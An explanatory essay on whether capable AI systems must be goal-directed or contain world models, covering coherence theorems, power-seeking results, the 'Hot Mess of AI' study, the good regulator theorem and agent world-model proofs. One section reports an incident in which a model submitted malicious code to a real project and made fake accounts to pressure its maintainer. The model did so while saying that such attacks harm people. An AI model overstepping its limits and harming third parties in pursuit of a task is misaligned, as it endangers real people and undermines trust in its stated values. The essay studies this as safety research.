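
Bales agrees with Shah that we can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. To make a prediction, we need to limit the utility functions it might have. We could assume, for example, that they are fairly simple and concern outcomes.

The delivery drone shows what this adds. Its utilities were 10 for a punctual parcel, 6 for a late one and 0 for a lost one. Suppose it discovers a new route on which the parcel has a 70% chance of arriving on time and otherwise gets lost. The new route's expected utility is 7 and the long route's is 6, so we can predict that the drone will prefer the new one. Shah's construction can't predict this, because we would need to know whether the drone's policy is to take the new route before we could calculate the utility of taking it.

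Bales gives two possible reasons to expect simple utilities. Simple functions take less computation, and successful agents may generally have a bias towards simplicity. But simplicity alone doesn't show that a system pursues goals, because a robot that twitches at random is also simple. We need evidence that a simple goal explains the system's behaviour better than a simple rule without a goal does. Bales suggests studying current AI techniques, on the assumption that future systems will develop from them. This would mean giving up the original hope of using minimal assumptions to predict what advanced AI will be like.

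If utilities are assigned to outcomes, we can prove something like Omohundro's prediction about resources. Suppose a system can turn left, which leads to one final state, or right, which lets it choose among three. If we draw the four utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. A system that looks far enough ahead will therefore turn right three times out of four. Alex Turner has proved more general results showing that keeping more options open is the better choice under most utility functions. Twitching is still the better choice under some utility functions, but these are rare among those drawn at random. Developers don't choose training objectives at random, so applying the result to a real system requires an argument that its utilities are typical in the relevant way.

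Training could also supply the missing premise. One reply to Shah is that almost any reinforcement learning environment that bases reward on later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. A system could prefer histories that contain pointless trades, but it would score badly, and training would remove that preference. Natural selection should likewise act against animals that waste energy.

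This is a good reply, but it adds the premise that training makes the system care about later outcomes. That premise has considerable support in current AI, because developers now reward language models for reaching correct answers and completing tasks. But once we know this, the theorem adds little to the argument. If a company rewards a system for producing working software, we can expect the system to try to produce working software without assuming that its preferences satisfy the four axioms.

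It is harder to predict how far such a goal will extend. Chess programs play far better than humans and reliably choose moves that help them win. But a critic of Omohundro's argument objected that nobody had seen a chess program shut down other programs on the same computer to get more processing power.

Another participant in that discussion imagined how AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, might do something similar. Suppose it examines so many positions that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system may then close other programs, which would free memory for the search and improve AlphaZero's play. Training would reinforce the habit even though AlphaZero had never represented the other programs. The example shows how training on outcomes could lead a system to acquire resources, but whether this happens depends on how the operating system manages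 memory, which a coherence theorem can't predict.

### Language models as predictors

Language models first became capable through pretraining, which does not reward outcomes in the world. A model receives part of an existing text, and its score depends only on how well it predicts what comes next. To do this well, it has to continue a detective's dialogue in one passage and a thief's in the next. Early language models could therefore imitate many characters but showed no steady aim of their own from one prompt to another.

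Sceptics had anticipated something like this. In the discussion of Shah's objection, one participant suggested that a system might learn a detailed model of the world through self-supervised learning, such as predicting text, without having goals. People could then use what it had learned to specify human values or to help with safety research. DragonGod similarly doubted that base language models are agents.

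A defender of goal-directed models of AI argued that systems which learn to plan by imitating people could not compete with systems built to plan. On this view, predictors could exist, but they would not be the most powerful systems for long.

Both sides were partly right. Pretraining is intense optimisation, yet it produced broadly capable systems without stable goals, which is strong evidence against inferring goals from capability alone. But we can infer little from it about what happens when developers reward outcomes, which they soon began to do.

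Shah's expectations changed for a similar reason. He wrote that he had not expected deep reinforcement learning to lead to AGI when he first made his objection. He later came to think this was more likely, and that change, rather than a new theorem, made him more confident that powerful AI would be goal-directed. He still thought it unclear whether reinforcement learning would make AI goal-directed.

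### Agents that complete long tasks

Developers then trained language models to use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. The testing organisation METR tracks their progress using the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes humans with relevant expertise. METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

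At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours in 28 months. A separate METR report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

To see roughly what such growth requires, suppose that a fatal mistake is equally likely in each hour of work. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of getting through each hour, while a model with a 16-hour horizon has a chance of 0.5^(1/16), or about 96%. Real tasks differ in more than length, so this is only an illustration, but a model that often lost track of its goal could not finish work of this kind.

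Language models that complete long tasks are goal-directed in Grace's sense, at least while they work on one, because they take different actions in different circumstances to make a particular outcome more likely. But the user usually chooses that outcome, and the next user can choose another. Completing a long task therefore shows that a model can pursue a goal it has been given, but not that it has a goal of its own that lasts from one task to the next.

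The prediction that capable AI would become goal-directed therefore succeeded, but this is only weak evidence that goal-directedness follows from coherence. Companies wanted systems that could do useful work and trained them to do it, as Shah had expected.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Even a system that usually completes its task may fail because it pursues the wrong goal or because it behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance between these kinds of failure. They gave models the same task many times and split the average error into two parts:

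error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent pattern. This is different from coherence among preferences, because a model could have high error-incoherence without having cyclic preferences.

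Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question with two options and picks the correct one with probability p. If we measure error by adding the squared differences from the right answer across both options, the error is 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)², and the variance is 2p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. If the model is wrong 90% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.1. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.9, because its errors are departures from its usual, correct answer.

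For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the logarithms of the model's probabilities, but they found similar patterns with squared error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from GPQA and general-knowledge questions from MMLU, fixed software bugs from SWE-bench, and responded to questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 samples per question. For the software tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed, so the measure covered the code's results and not how the model wrote it.

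The main findings were:

| Comparison | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions with longer reasoning or more actions, compared with those with less | Higher across all the tasks |
| Longer attempts at the same question, compared with shorter ones | Higher |
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Lower |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Higher, but the trend was noisy |
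| Giving a model a larger reasoning budget | Slightly lower, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Lower |

Questions that take longer to answer are usually harder, so difficulty could explain the first result. It cannot fully explain the second, which comes from comparing attempts at the same question. Longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer ones were less consistent. This is still a correlation, and a model may reason for longer because it has already become confused.

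The researchers also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

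They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal, more like industrial accidents than the persistent pursuit of a wrong aim. They think this makes it more important to study reward hacking, in which a system finds unintended ways to score well, and training objectives that don't match what developers want.

### Why inconsistent errors can come from a system with goals

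High variance does not show that a system lacks a goal. If the delivery drone tries to land on a small pad in gusting wind, it may miss by a metre in a different direction each time. Its errors are nearly all variance, yet it aims at the same pad on every flight. Hägele and colleagues allow for this when they describe their small transformers as having learned the right objective but pursuing it unreliably.

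A model that always gives the wrong date for a battle makes a consistent error, but it may simply have learned a false fact.

Error-incoherence also measures a proportion, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though the variance has halved. METR's results therefore do not contradict the study. Longer time horizons show that agents fail less often, but the remaining failures could still be mostly inconsistent.

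Because error-incoherence compares separate runs, it also cannot distinguish an agent that picks a utility function at random for each run, like the one discussed under Thornley's post, from an agent that makes random mistakes throughout. Suppose a model sabotages its work in one run out of ten and does it properly in the other nine. With only these two outcomes, its error-incoherence is 0.9, even if it plans the sabotage carefully and carries it through to the end.

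The researchers measured how much the models' answers to open-ended safety questions varied by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnecting it differently almost every time. The different answers might reflect different aims, or they might be different arguments for the same conclusion.

Hägele and colleagues also argue that language models, before reinforcement learning, are dynamical systems (systems that move from state to state according to some rule) but not optimisers. They add that only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. This is true, but almost any exact behaviour is rare in that sense, including playing legal chess. Training does not pick systems at random, so the chance of getting an optimiser depends on how strongly training favours them.

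The point about accumulated errors is stronger. Small variations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again. The growth in time horizons suggests that newer agents are better at correcting their mistakes as they go.

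Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. If the objective is wrong, better training will reduce variance and the first kind of bias but not the second, which they worry would then dominate. Their results are therefore compatible with very capable systems consistently pursuing the wrong goal if developers reward the wrong thing.

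A more direct test for goals would keep the apparent goal fixed and change the obstacles. If the drone still heads for the same address when its usual route is closed, its charging station has moved and the weather has changed, we have good reason to attribute a goal to it, even if it crashes in a different place each time.

### What a model says and what it does

An incident in July 2026 shows why asking a system about its goals can fail to identify them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

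Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation and also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situations it faced. The model frequently carried out attacks even in situations where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

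We can describe this gap in several ways. If the model's actions reveal its preferences, it ranked completing the task above avoiding harm, and its choices may have been consistent. If it does prefer to avoid harm, it acted against that preference. A third possibility is that answering a question and working on a task may bring out different behaviour, so no single set of preferences explains both. Anthropic found a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". This fits the first description best but does not rule out the others.

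The AISI results show that a model can give a sensible answer about harm and then act as if the answer made no difference. So even a perfect score on the consistency tests by Mazeika and colleagues or Ajayi and colleagues would be weak evidence about what the same model will pursue as an agent.

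## The good regulator theorem

Coherence arguments are about how a capable system chooses, while the good regulator theorem is supposed to show what such a system must contain. The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who makes a successful regulator has also made a model of whatever it regulates, even unintentionally. They thought this also showed that the brain must model its environment.

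"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) has more than 1,700 citations. If its title were true, we could infer from an AI system's success alone that it models the world, but the proof establishes a much weaker result.

### What the 1970 proof establishes

The theorem concerns a system S, whose state varies at random, and a regulator R, which responds to that state with an action. The state and the action together determine an outcome, Z. In the usual illustration, S is the weather, R is a thermostat with an outdoor sensor, and Z is the indoor temperature. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about S.

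Conant and Ashby considered defining success as keeping the outcome within a set of good events. They chose low entropy instead, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy is 0 if the temperature indoors is always the same, and about 1.58 bits if three temperatures are equally likely.

Suppose the thermostat controls a wine cellar with walls so thick that it stays at 12 °C if left alone. The thermostat can leave everything off, run a fan that draws in outside air, or turn on a heater. Cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely, and the cellar's temperature is:

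| Weather | Off | Fan | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 12 °C | 8 °C | 18 °C |
| Mild | 12 °C | 12 °C | 20 °C |
| Hot | 12 °C | 17 °C | 23 °C |

The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between actions with different outcomes. For example, the thermostat tosses a coin between "off" and "heater" in cold weather and otherwise stays off. The cellar is then at 12 °C five times out of six and at 18 °C the rest of the time, so the entropy is 0.65 bits.
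2. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common always lowers the entropy. If the thermostat stays off in cold weather too, the entropy falls to 0. A regulator that mixes outcomes within one state is therefore never optimal.
3. An optimal regulator can still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, such as "off" and "fan" in mild weather. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. Always taking one of the two actions gives the same entropy.
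4. After this simplification, the regulator has exactly one action for each state of the system.

Conant and Ashby call this function from states to actions a model of the system. So the theorem shows only that the simplest optimal regulators respond deterministically to the system's state.

In the wine cellar, one such rule is to keep the thermostat off whatever the weather. This "model" is a constant function, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Even a thermostat with a dead battery would follow the rule. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) concludes that it makes no sense to call such a regulator a model of the system.

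Low entropy also differs from success in the ordinary sense. If the table described a bedroom, the optimal thermostat would still hold it at 12 °C. Harwood repeats another writer's example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350 °F, which counts as good regulation by this measure.

We could apply the theorem to a language model by treating the prompt as the system's state and the answer as the action. The theorem would then predict that the best and simplest model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A lookup table does that too, so we can't infer anything about what is inside the model from this prediction.

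### How readers described the flaw

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators might not be models, but wrote that all of these are unnecessarily complex. They also noted that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one could make almost any claim true by choosing the right definition. Yet their abstract describes the regulator as isomorphic with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one correspondence, while their proof allows a regulator that takes the same action in every state.

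In a 2016 blog post, the mathematician John Baez said he had got stuck on the paper because it did not clearly state its hypotheses or its conclusion. He worked out a version of what he guessed the theorem was. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper's claim is false if making a model means working out a system's variables from information about them. The proof gives the regulator the system's state as an input, so there is nothing to work out. A device that just repeated its weather reading would count as a model of the weather. A 2022 post, *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, called the main theorem "correct but trivial".

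One of Harwood's readers objected to the thermostat example. An ordinary thermostat measures the room, not the weather, so it responds to Z and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Harwood replied that the diagram covers a single moment, and that a chain of such diagrams could represent feedback over time. The reader answered that the links in the chain would still be wrong, because the controller senses the outcome.

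Conant and Ashby had mostly set aside regulators of this kind, which they considered inferior because they act only after something has gone wrong. In their example, a cow's brain generates more heat if its blood cools. Usually, though, the cow's skin detects cold air first, and its body responds before the blood has cooled.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first gave the regulator some evidence X, such as a weather forecast, instead of the state S. The best action then depends only on P(S | X), the probabilities of the possible states given that evidence. An optimal regulator with no needless variation therefore acts as if it had calculated these probabilities and then ignored the original evidence. He proved this for regulators that maximise expected utility and was unsure whether it held for those that minimise entropy. Harwood later extended the entropy version to imperfect information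 in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

This is still an as-if result, like the representation theorems. To reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth had the information arrive in two rounds. The regulator first receives X and stores some information about it, M. It then receives Y, which determines the task, and must act using only M and Y.

Suppose a thermostat protects the water pipes in an empty house. In the afternoon it receives a forecast, then loses its internet connection. At night it receives the price of running the heater until morning. If there is a frost while the heater is off, the pipes will burst and cause £100 of damage. The thermostat should therefore turn on the heater whenever the chance of frost, multiplied by £100, is more than the price.

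If heating always costs £50, the thermostat does not need to store whether the chance of frost was 30% or 40%, because it should leave the heater off either way. If heating might cost £35, it does need to, because the heater is worth running at 40% but not at 30%. If any price from £0 to £100 is possible, every difference in probability changes the best choice at some price, so the memory has to distinguish all the probabilities.

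Two forecasts that give the same 40% chance of frost in different words never call for different actions. If the thermostat must use as little memory as possible, it should keep no record of which one it received. Its memory then corresponds exactly to the probability of frost.

Wentworth's general result needs four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions are optimal.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to keep it until it acts.
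- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task.

Under these conditions, M must be equivalent to P(S | X), though it can be encoded in any way. This is a much better reason to expect a model than the 1970 proof, because a regulator that stored nothing would fail at some of the tasks. Without the penalty for storage, we could still work out the probabilities from M, but M might be a complete copy of the forecast.

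Readers of Wentworth's post soon applied the theorem to neural networks, with the training data as X, the network's weights as M, and a new input as Y. Wentworth agreed with the outline but said applying the theorem to any particular network would need careful setup. For a language model, the theorem suggests that training on a huge variety of text and tasks will make the weights retain whatever information in the training data is relevant to those tasks. A model trained only to label film reviews as positive or negative could discard almost all other information about the films.

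This is a substantive prediction about content, and the wide range of questions language models can answer fits it. But the proof covers only optimal regulators with minimal storage. Language models make mistakes, and ordinary training does not directly penalise them for storing more than they need. The argument is also weaker within a single conversation. A transformer doesn't have to condense earlier text into a summary while that text still fits in the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), because it can look back at the text itself.

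### The internal model principle

A related result in control theory, the internal model principle, applies to thermostats that measure the room. Harwood's critical reader pointed out that devices for precise temperature control often use a PID controller, which senses only the temperature it controls and seems to contain no model. But *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) uses the integrator, which is part of a PID controller, as a familiar example of an internal model.

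To see why, suppose a room loses one unit of heat per hour for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. A simple controller supplies nine units per hour for each degree the room is below 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, where it gains and loses 18 units per hour. It can't settle at 20 °C, because the controller supplies no heat at that temperature. Supplying 99 units per degree would bring the room to 19.8 °C, but no multiplier removes the error completely.

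An integrator removes the remaining error by adding up the errors over time and setting the heating according to the total. The total rises for as long as the room is too cold. Once the room settles at 20 °C, the error is zero and the total stays constant, at a level that supplies the 20 units per hour the room needs. The integrator can therefore keep producing the constant output needed to cancel a constant loss of heat, even with no error to respond to. In this limited sense, it is a model of a constant disturbance. If the temperature outside rose and fell every 24 hours, perfect control would require a component that can generate a 24-hour cycle by itself.

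A heater fixed at 20 units per hour would also keep this room at 20 °C, but only until the insulation deteriorated. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems: a controller that keeps the error at zero despite small changes of this kind must use feedback from the variable it regulates and must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or the target.

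Wonham's 2018 paper gives a more abstract version for systems that move from state to state in discrete steps. It assumes that:

- The outside world runs by itself, and the controller and whatever it controls eventually settle into following it.
- Regulation is perfect.
- The controller receives a signal only when there is an error. While there is none, its next state depends only on its current one.
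- Any two different states of the outside world eventually lead to different controller states. Wonham calls this detectability.

Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* explains the proof in plain terms. Suppose two states of the outside world could occur with the same controller state while there is no error. With no signal coming in, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. But detectability requires the sequences to differ at some point, so each state of the world must have its own controller state, and the two must change in step.

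Much of the conclusion comes from the detectability assumption. Harwood suggests satisfying it by treating states of the world as identical if the controller never responds to them differently. In some systems, this merges all the states into one, which makes the model trivial.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with those in Bayesian accounts of the brain. It shows that an internal model of this type is a special case of Bayesian filtering, in which a system keeps updating its beliefs about something it cannot observe directly. The case is very simple because the beliefs change over time but no observation affects them. For example, a controller that cancels a daily temperature cycle works like a clock, which matches the position of the sun without measuring it.

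The principle predicts little about language models. It assumes that the controller cannot influence the outside world, but a user's next message usually depends on the model's last answer. A language model also receives much more than an error signal. If it controlled a building's heating, it could read a weather forecast instead of generating a daily cycle itself. Harwood asks whether the assumptions carry over to agents in general, and his short answer is somewhere between "sort of" and "no".

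### Reading beliefs into a regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator. They wanted to account for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their version needs far weaker assumptions, but it also uses a much weaker notion of having a model.

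In this setup, an agent and an environment affect each other in discrete, deterministic steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of their combined states, such as all those where the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, which is a non-empty subset of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

Suppose the room warms by 1 °C per step while the heater is on and cools by 1 °C per step while it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 20 °C or below, turns it off at 24 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. If the heater is on at 20 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, the heater switches off, the room cools to 20 °C, and the cycle repeats. The states in this cycle form a regulating set.

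An observer can interpret the thermostat's state as a belief. In the cycle, the heater is on only when the room is between 20 °C and 23 °C, so the observer interprets "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Similarly, the observer interprets "off" as the belief that the temperature is between 21 °C and 24 °C.

These beliefs also change sensibly. If the heater is on, someone who believed the room was between 20 °C and 23 °C would expect it to be between 21 °C and 24 °C after the next step. If the sensor then showed that the room had not reached 24 °C, they would narrow this to between 21 °C and 23 °C. The thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is still 20 °C to 23 °C, which is vaguer than it could be but not wrong. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget such information, provided that its new belief includes every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

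The same construction works for any good regulator. For each state of the agent, the observer takes the agent's belief to be the set of all environment states that occur with that agent state in the regulating set. Because the agent and environment never leave the regulating set, the belief always includes the environment's true state. The regulating set lies inside the good set, so the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. Virgo and colleagues also prove the converse, so being a good regulator is equivalent to having an interpretation of this kind.

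The beliefs belong partly to the observer, because a regulator can have several regulating sets. The same thermostat has a larger one, which includes starting points outside the usual cycle:

| Heater | Belief from the usual cycle | Belief from the largest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20–23 °C | 19–24 °C |
| Off | 21–24 °C | 20–25 °C |

Neither column shows the thermostat's real belief. The observer also chooses what counts as the agent and what its goal is. If the thermostat would also regulate a greenhouse successfully, an observer could interpret it as having beliefs about a greenhouse rather than the room it is in.

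However, the observer can't attribute just any beliefs to the thermostat. If someone wired it backwards, so that it turned the heater on in a hot room, the temperature would always leave the good range eventually. There would be no regulating set, and so no interpretation on which the thermostat succeeds by its own beliefs.

The attributed beliefs may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Their theorem lets an observer attribute a belief about the door to it, but that belief never changes. Similarly, an observer could say that the wine cellar's thermostat, with a dead battery, always believes that the cellar is at 12 °C and that the weather could be anything. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, because the detective's attributed beliefs would change with the evidence and reflect real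 knowledge of the case. The theorem covers both the doorstop and the detective, and Virgo and colleagues leave a precise account of the difference to future work.

Suppose a language model, working as an agent, reliably keeps a company's calendar free of clashes. If the theorem applies, we can interpret the model as having beliefs about the calendar. The theorem may not apply directly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend their result to systems that involve chance. Even if it does apply, every successful regulator has such an interpretation, so we learn nothing about how the model works from finding one, including whether it tracks every meeting or simply rejects all new ones.

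A system could not succeed by rejecting every meeting request if it also had to find free slots, move meetings and explain who was busy. Wentworth's repair of the theorem and the 2025 proof that general agents contain world models both exclude trivial models this way, by requiring success at varied tasks.

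## The proof that general agents contain world models

Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem covers only optimal regulators that store as little as possible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that needs neither condition. It shows that if an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can ask the agent what it would do can work out approximately how its environment responds to every action. This holds even if the agent fails often, and it holds for any architecture.

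### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem describes an environment by its states, the actions available and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, if the delivery drone tries to land while hovering above a rooftop, it may reach the landing pad, or the wind may carry it somewhere else. In this theorem, a world model is an estimate of every such probability with bounded error. Someone with these estimates could simulate the environment step by step under any plan.

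The proof assumes that:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent always observes the current state.
- The agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer.

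The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best policy succeeds

If the best policy would get the machine repaired or reported 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must do so at least 30% of the time. The theorem assumes only that the agent succeeds often enough, whereas the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent.

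### Reading a probability from a choice

To find out how likely the drone is to land successfully, we can give it a goal with two alternatives. The drone commits to one by turning left or right before it tries to land. It must then attempt ten landings, returning to the hovering position after each. If it turned left, it must land successfully at most k times, and if it turned right, more than k times.

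If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, the two alternatives have these chances:

| k | At most k landings (turn left) | More than k landings (turn right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best policy turns right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more. We can therefore raise k until the drone's choice switches, and infer that it lands about seven times in ten. We don't need to look inside the drone or watch it land. Nothing else about the environment affects the choice, because the drone can always return to the hovering position eventually and the goal sets no time limit.

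A fallible drone may switch at a slightly different point. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The drone could turn either way when k is 6 or 7, but it must turn right at 5 and left at 8. It therefore switches at 6, 7 or 8, which puts our estimate between 60% and 80%.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome produces a complete world model. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that can handle every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n goals for each probability.

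### How accurate the model has to be

The estimate P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each landing attempt adds two subgoals, one for getting into position and one for the result, and the first move adds another. Fifty attempts therefore make a goal of depth 101. At that depth, the formula gives:

| True probability | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
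|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.014 |

In the last row, the error can be larger than the probability itself. An event with a 1% chance of happening on each attempt has a 61% chance of never happening in fifty attempts, so the best policy is to bet that it won't happen. The same bet is best for any probability below about 1.4%, including zero, so the agent can pass this test without distinguishing rare events from impossible ones.

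For an agent that never fails, the bound falls below P only at a depth of about 200 when P is 1%, and about 2,000 when P is 0.1%. This gap matters for reasoning about safety, because a drone could meet the theorem's requirements at depth 101 while its policy gave no information about a one-in-a-thousand accident that injures someone.

Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent is at least a hundredth as likely as the best policy to succeed at every goal up to depth 10,001, the bound for P = 0.5 is again 0.07. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need an accurate model to achieve long sequences of subgoals, even if they often fail.

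### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent doesn't need a world model of this kind to be perfect at every goal about the state that immediately follows its next action. To achieve such goals as often as possible, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The drone should try to land if landing has a 90% chance of getting it onto the pad and hovering has a 10% chance. It should also try to land if the chances are 2% and 1%.

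Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent like this, which they call myopic, isn't guaranteed to narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability. Their proof uses environments where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can learn nothing about them from the agent's choices. In other environments, an observer can still learn from a myopic policy which of two actions is more likely to work.

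Neither theorem applies usefully to an agent that is good only at goals like "eventually reach the charging station." Depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence, so this goal has a depth of only 1, however long the journey, and the first theorem gives no useful bound. The second theorem doesn't cover the goal because it isn't immediate.

### Recovering models from agents that sometimes fail

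Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. Then they gave the agents goals of various depths and estimated the transition probabilities from their first moves, using a simplified version of the method. The average errors included:

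| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with the most experience. This suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice. Later work on average-case theorems includes *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026).

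Deeper goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because these agents had learned the wrong probabilities, and deeper goals could only reveal those errors more precisely. Richens and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for such agents. If an agent acts competently according to its own model of the world, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

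Each agent in the experiment estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, so the experiment does not show that agents develop world models without being designed to. The extraction method recovered each agent's model from its choices alone, which is a real success. But the paper's boldest conclusion is that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that any agent trained to be general must learn a world model. An experiment on agents trained without an explicit model would have been more relevant to that conclusion.

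### Random choices and missing observations

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and they rarely observe everything relevant about their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents with both features.

Randomness weakens the conclusion. If the drone tosses a coin to decide its first move, it has a 50% chance of choosing the alternative that turns out to be true. This is at least half as good as the best policy, so it can have a failure rate of 0.5 on these goals without any information about its chance of landing. Cifuentes proved that random agents with failure rates below 0.5 need such information, though the error can be larger. At depth 101, with a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.4, his bound on the error is about 0.18, compared with 0.09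 for a deterministic agent.

The theorem still holds when the agent observes nothing. If the drone has no sensors, it can still move at random, and with no time limit it will eventually make fifty attempts to land on the roof, although it will never detect that it has done so. Its first move is the only decision that requires any information. The goals in the proof therefore mainly test whether the agent can tell which of two results is more likely, and hardly test whether it can navigate.

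Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it depends on defining goals by the true state of the environment. If the goals concerned only what the drone observes, and everything looked the same to it, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because random wandering would no longer be the best way to reach the roof.

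Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are sufficient. In the original proof, every possible order of successes and failures counts as a separate alternative, and there are more than 100 trillion ways to succeed exactly 25 times in 50 attempts. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives, such as landing on the next attempt or failing on each of the next three. If the chance of landing is 30%, the chance of failing three times in a row is 34%, and the chance of failing four times in a row is 24%. The best policy therefore bets on failure when the alternative to landing is three failures, and on landing when it is four. From those two choices, one can infer that the chance of landing is between about 28% and 32%. This makes the theorem considerably stronger, because it applies to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

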